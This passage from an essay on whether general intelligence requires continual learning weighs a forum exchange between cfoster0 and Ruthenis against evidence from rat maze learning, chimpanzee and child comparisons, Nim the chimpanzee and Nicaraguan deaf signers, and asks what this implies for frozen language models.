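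cfoster0, who credits human ability to accumulated content, replied that other animals probably run similar learning algorithms on similar brains, some of them smaller. On this account, language and culture act as programs that each person learns from outside. Nobody can explain the rules of a game to an animal without language, so its failure to learn from an explanation tells us nothing about how it plans. Ruthenis answered that language and culture could not exist without the algorithm, so that to explain the gap by one is to explain it by the other.

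Neither of them cited experiments, but some experiments bear on the dispute. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander for ten days through a maze with no food in it. When food appeared, these rats were soon making as few wrong turns as rats that had found food there every day. They had learned the layout before they had a use for it, so animals do not always learn a thing and its value together. However, rats evolved to find their way around, and the experiment does not show that they could plan with arbitrary concepts.

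Evidence for the importance of culture comes from a 2007 study by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, who gave the same tests to chimpanzees and two-year-old children. The two groups did about equally well on problems about space, quantities and causes, but the children were much better at learning from a demonstration and at understanding what someone was trying to do. This difference could produce an enormous gap in knowledge by adulthood, even if both groups began with much the same ability to reason about objects. A more general human ability may also develop after the age of two.

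Exposure to culture is not enough by itself. In the 1970s the psychologist Herbert Terrace had people raise a chimpanzee called Nim and teach him signs. Terrace concluded that Nim mostly imitated his teachers and that his longer strings of signs were repetitive. This supports Ruthenis to the extent that people must have some ability chimpanzees lack, but that ability could be a talent for language rather than a general planning algorithm. The difference could also be partly due to scale. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has roughly 86 billion neurons, about as many as expected for a primate brain of that size.

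Deaf children in Nicaragua provide evidence for both sides. New schools brought them together from the late 1970s. They had no sign language in common, so they created one, and younger pupils made it richer. They did not need a finished language from outside, and Ruthenis's account would lead one to expect this. But in 2009 Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported that adults from the first group, who had few signs for thinking and believing, were worse than younger signers at predicting what someone with a mistaken belief would do. The adults improved after learning more of these signs. The study was small, but it suggests that new words can give an adult a new way to reason, and the interpreter claim would lead us to look for the same effect in a model. In people, though, learning the words presumably changed synapses as well.

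Animals' synapses change throughout life, as people's do. Chimpanzees, crows and rats all learn continually, but none of them has produced a science, so the ability to keep updating a brain is not enough to produce whatever makes people unusual. Lasting change might still be necessary for general intelligence, but adding it to a language model would not guarantee general intelligence.

### What a single example can establish

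Ruthenis counts only humans and "some human collectives" as known systems of the kind AGI would belong to. The collectives complicate the appeal to human brains, because a field such as chemistry, like the sealed data centre, keeps much of its progress as text. But the field is not a frozen system, since its members have to study that text.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares developing general intelligence to developing flight. Engineers built aeroplanes with engines and fixed wings without first learning how to fly by flapping. Similarly, a frozen model with long contexts and good notes might reach general intelligence by a route no animal has taken. The essay also raises the same worry as Ruthenis, that such a model may only recombine the concepts it already has.

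Human brains show that a system with changing connections can be generally intelligent, but not whether one with fixed connections could be, because no living person has a brain in which every synapse has stopped changing. Human minds also don't show that the interpreter claim is true of transformers. People can follow written instructions that are new to them, but they acquired that ability through evolution and childhood, which are different processes from gradient descent on text.
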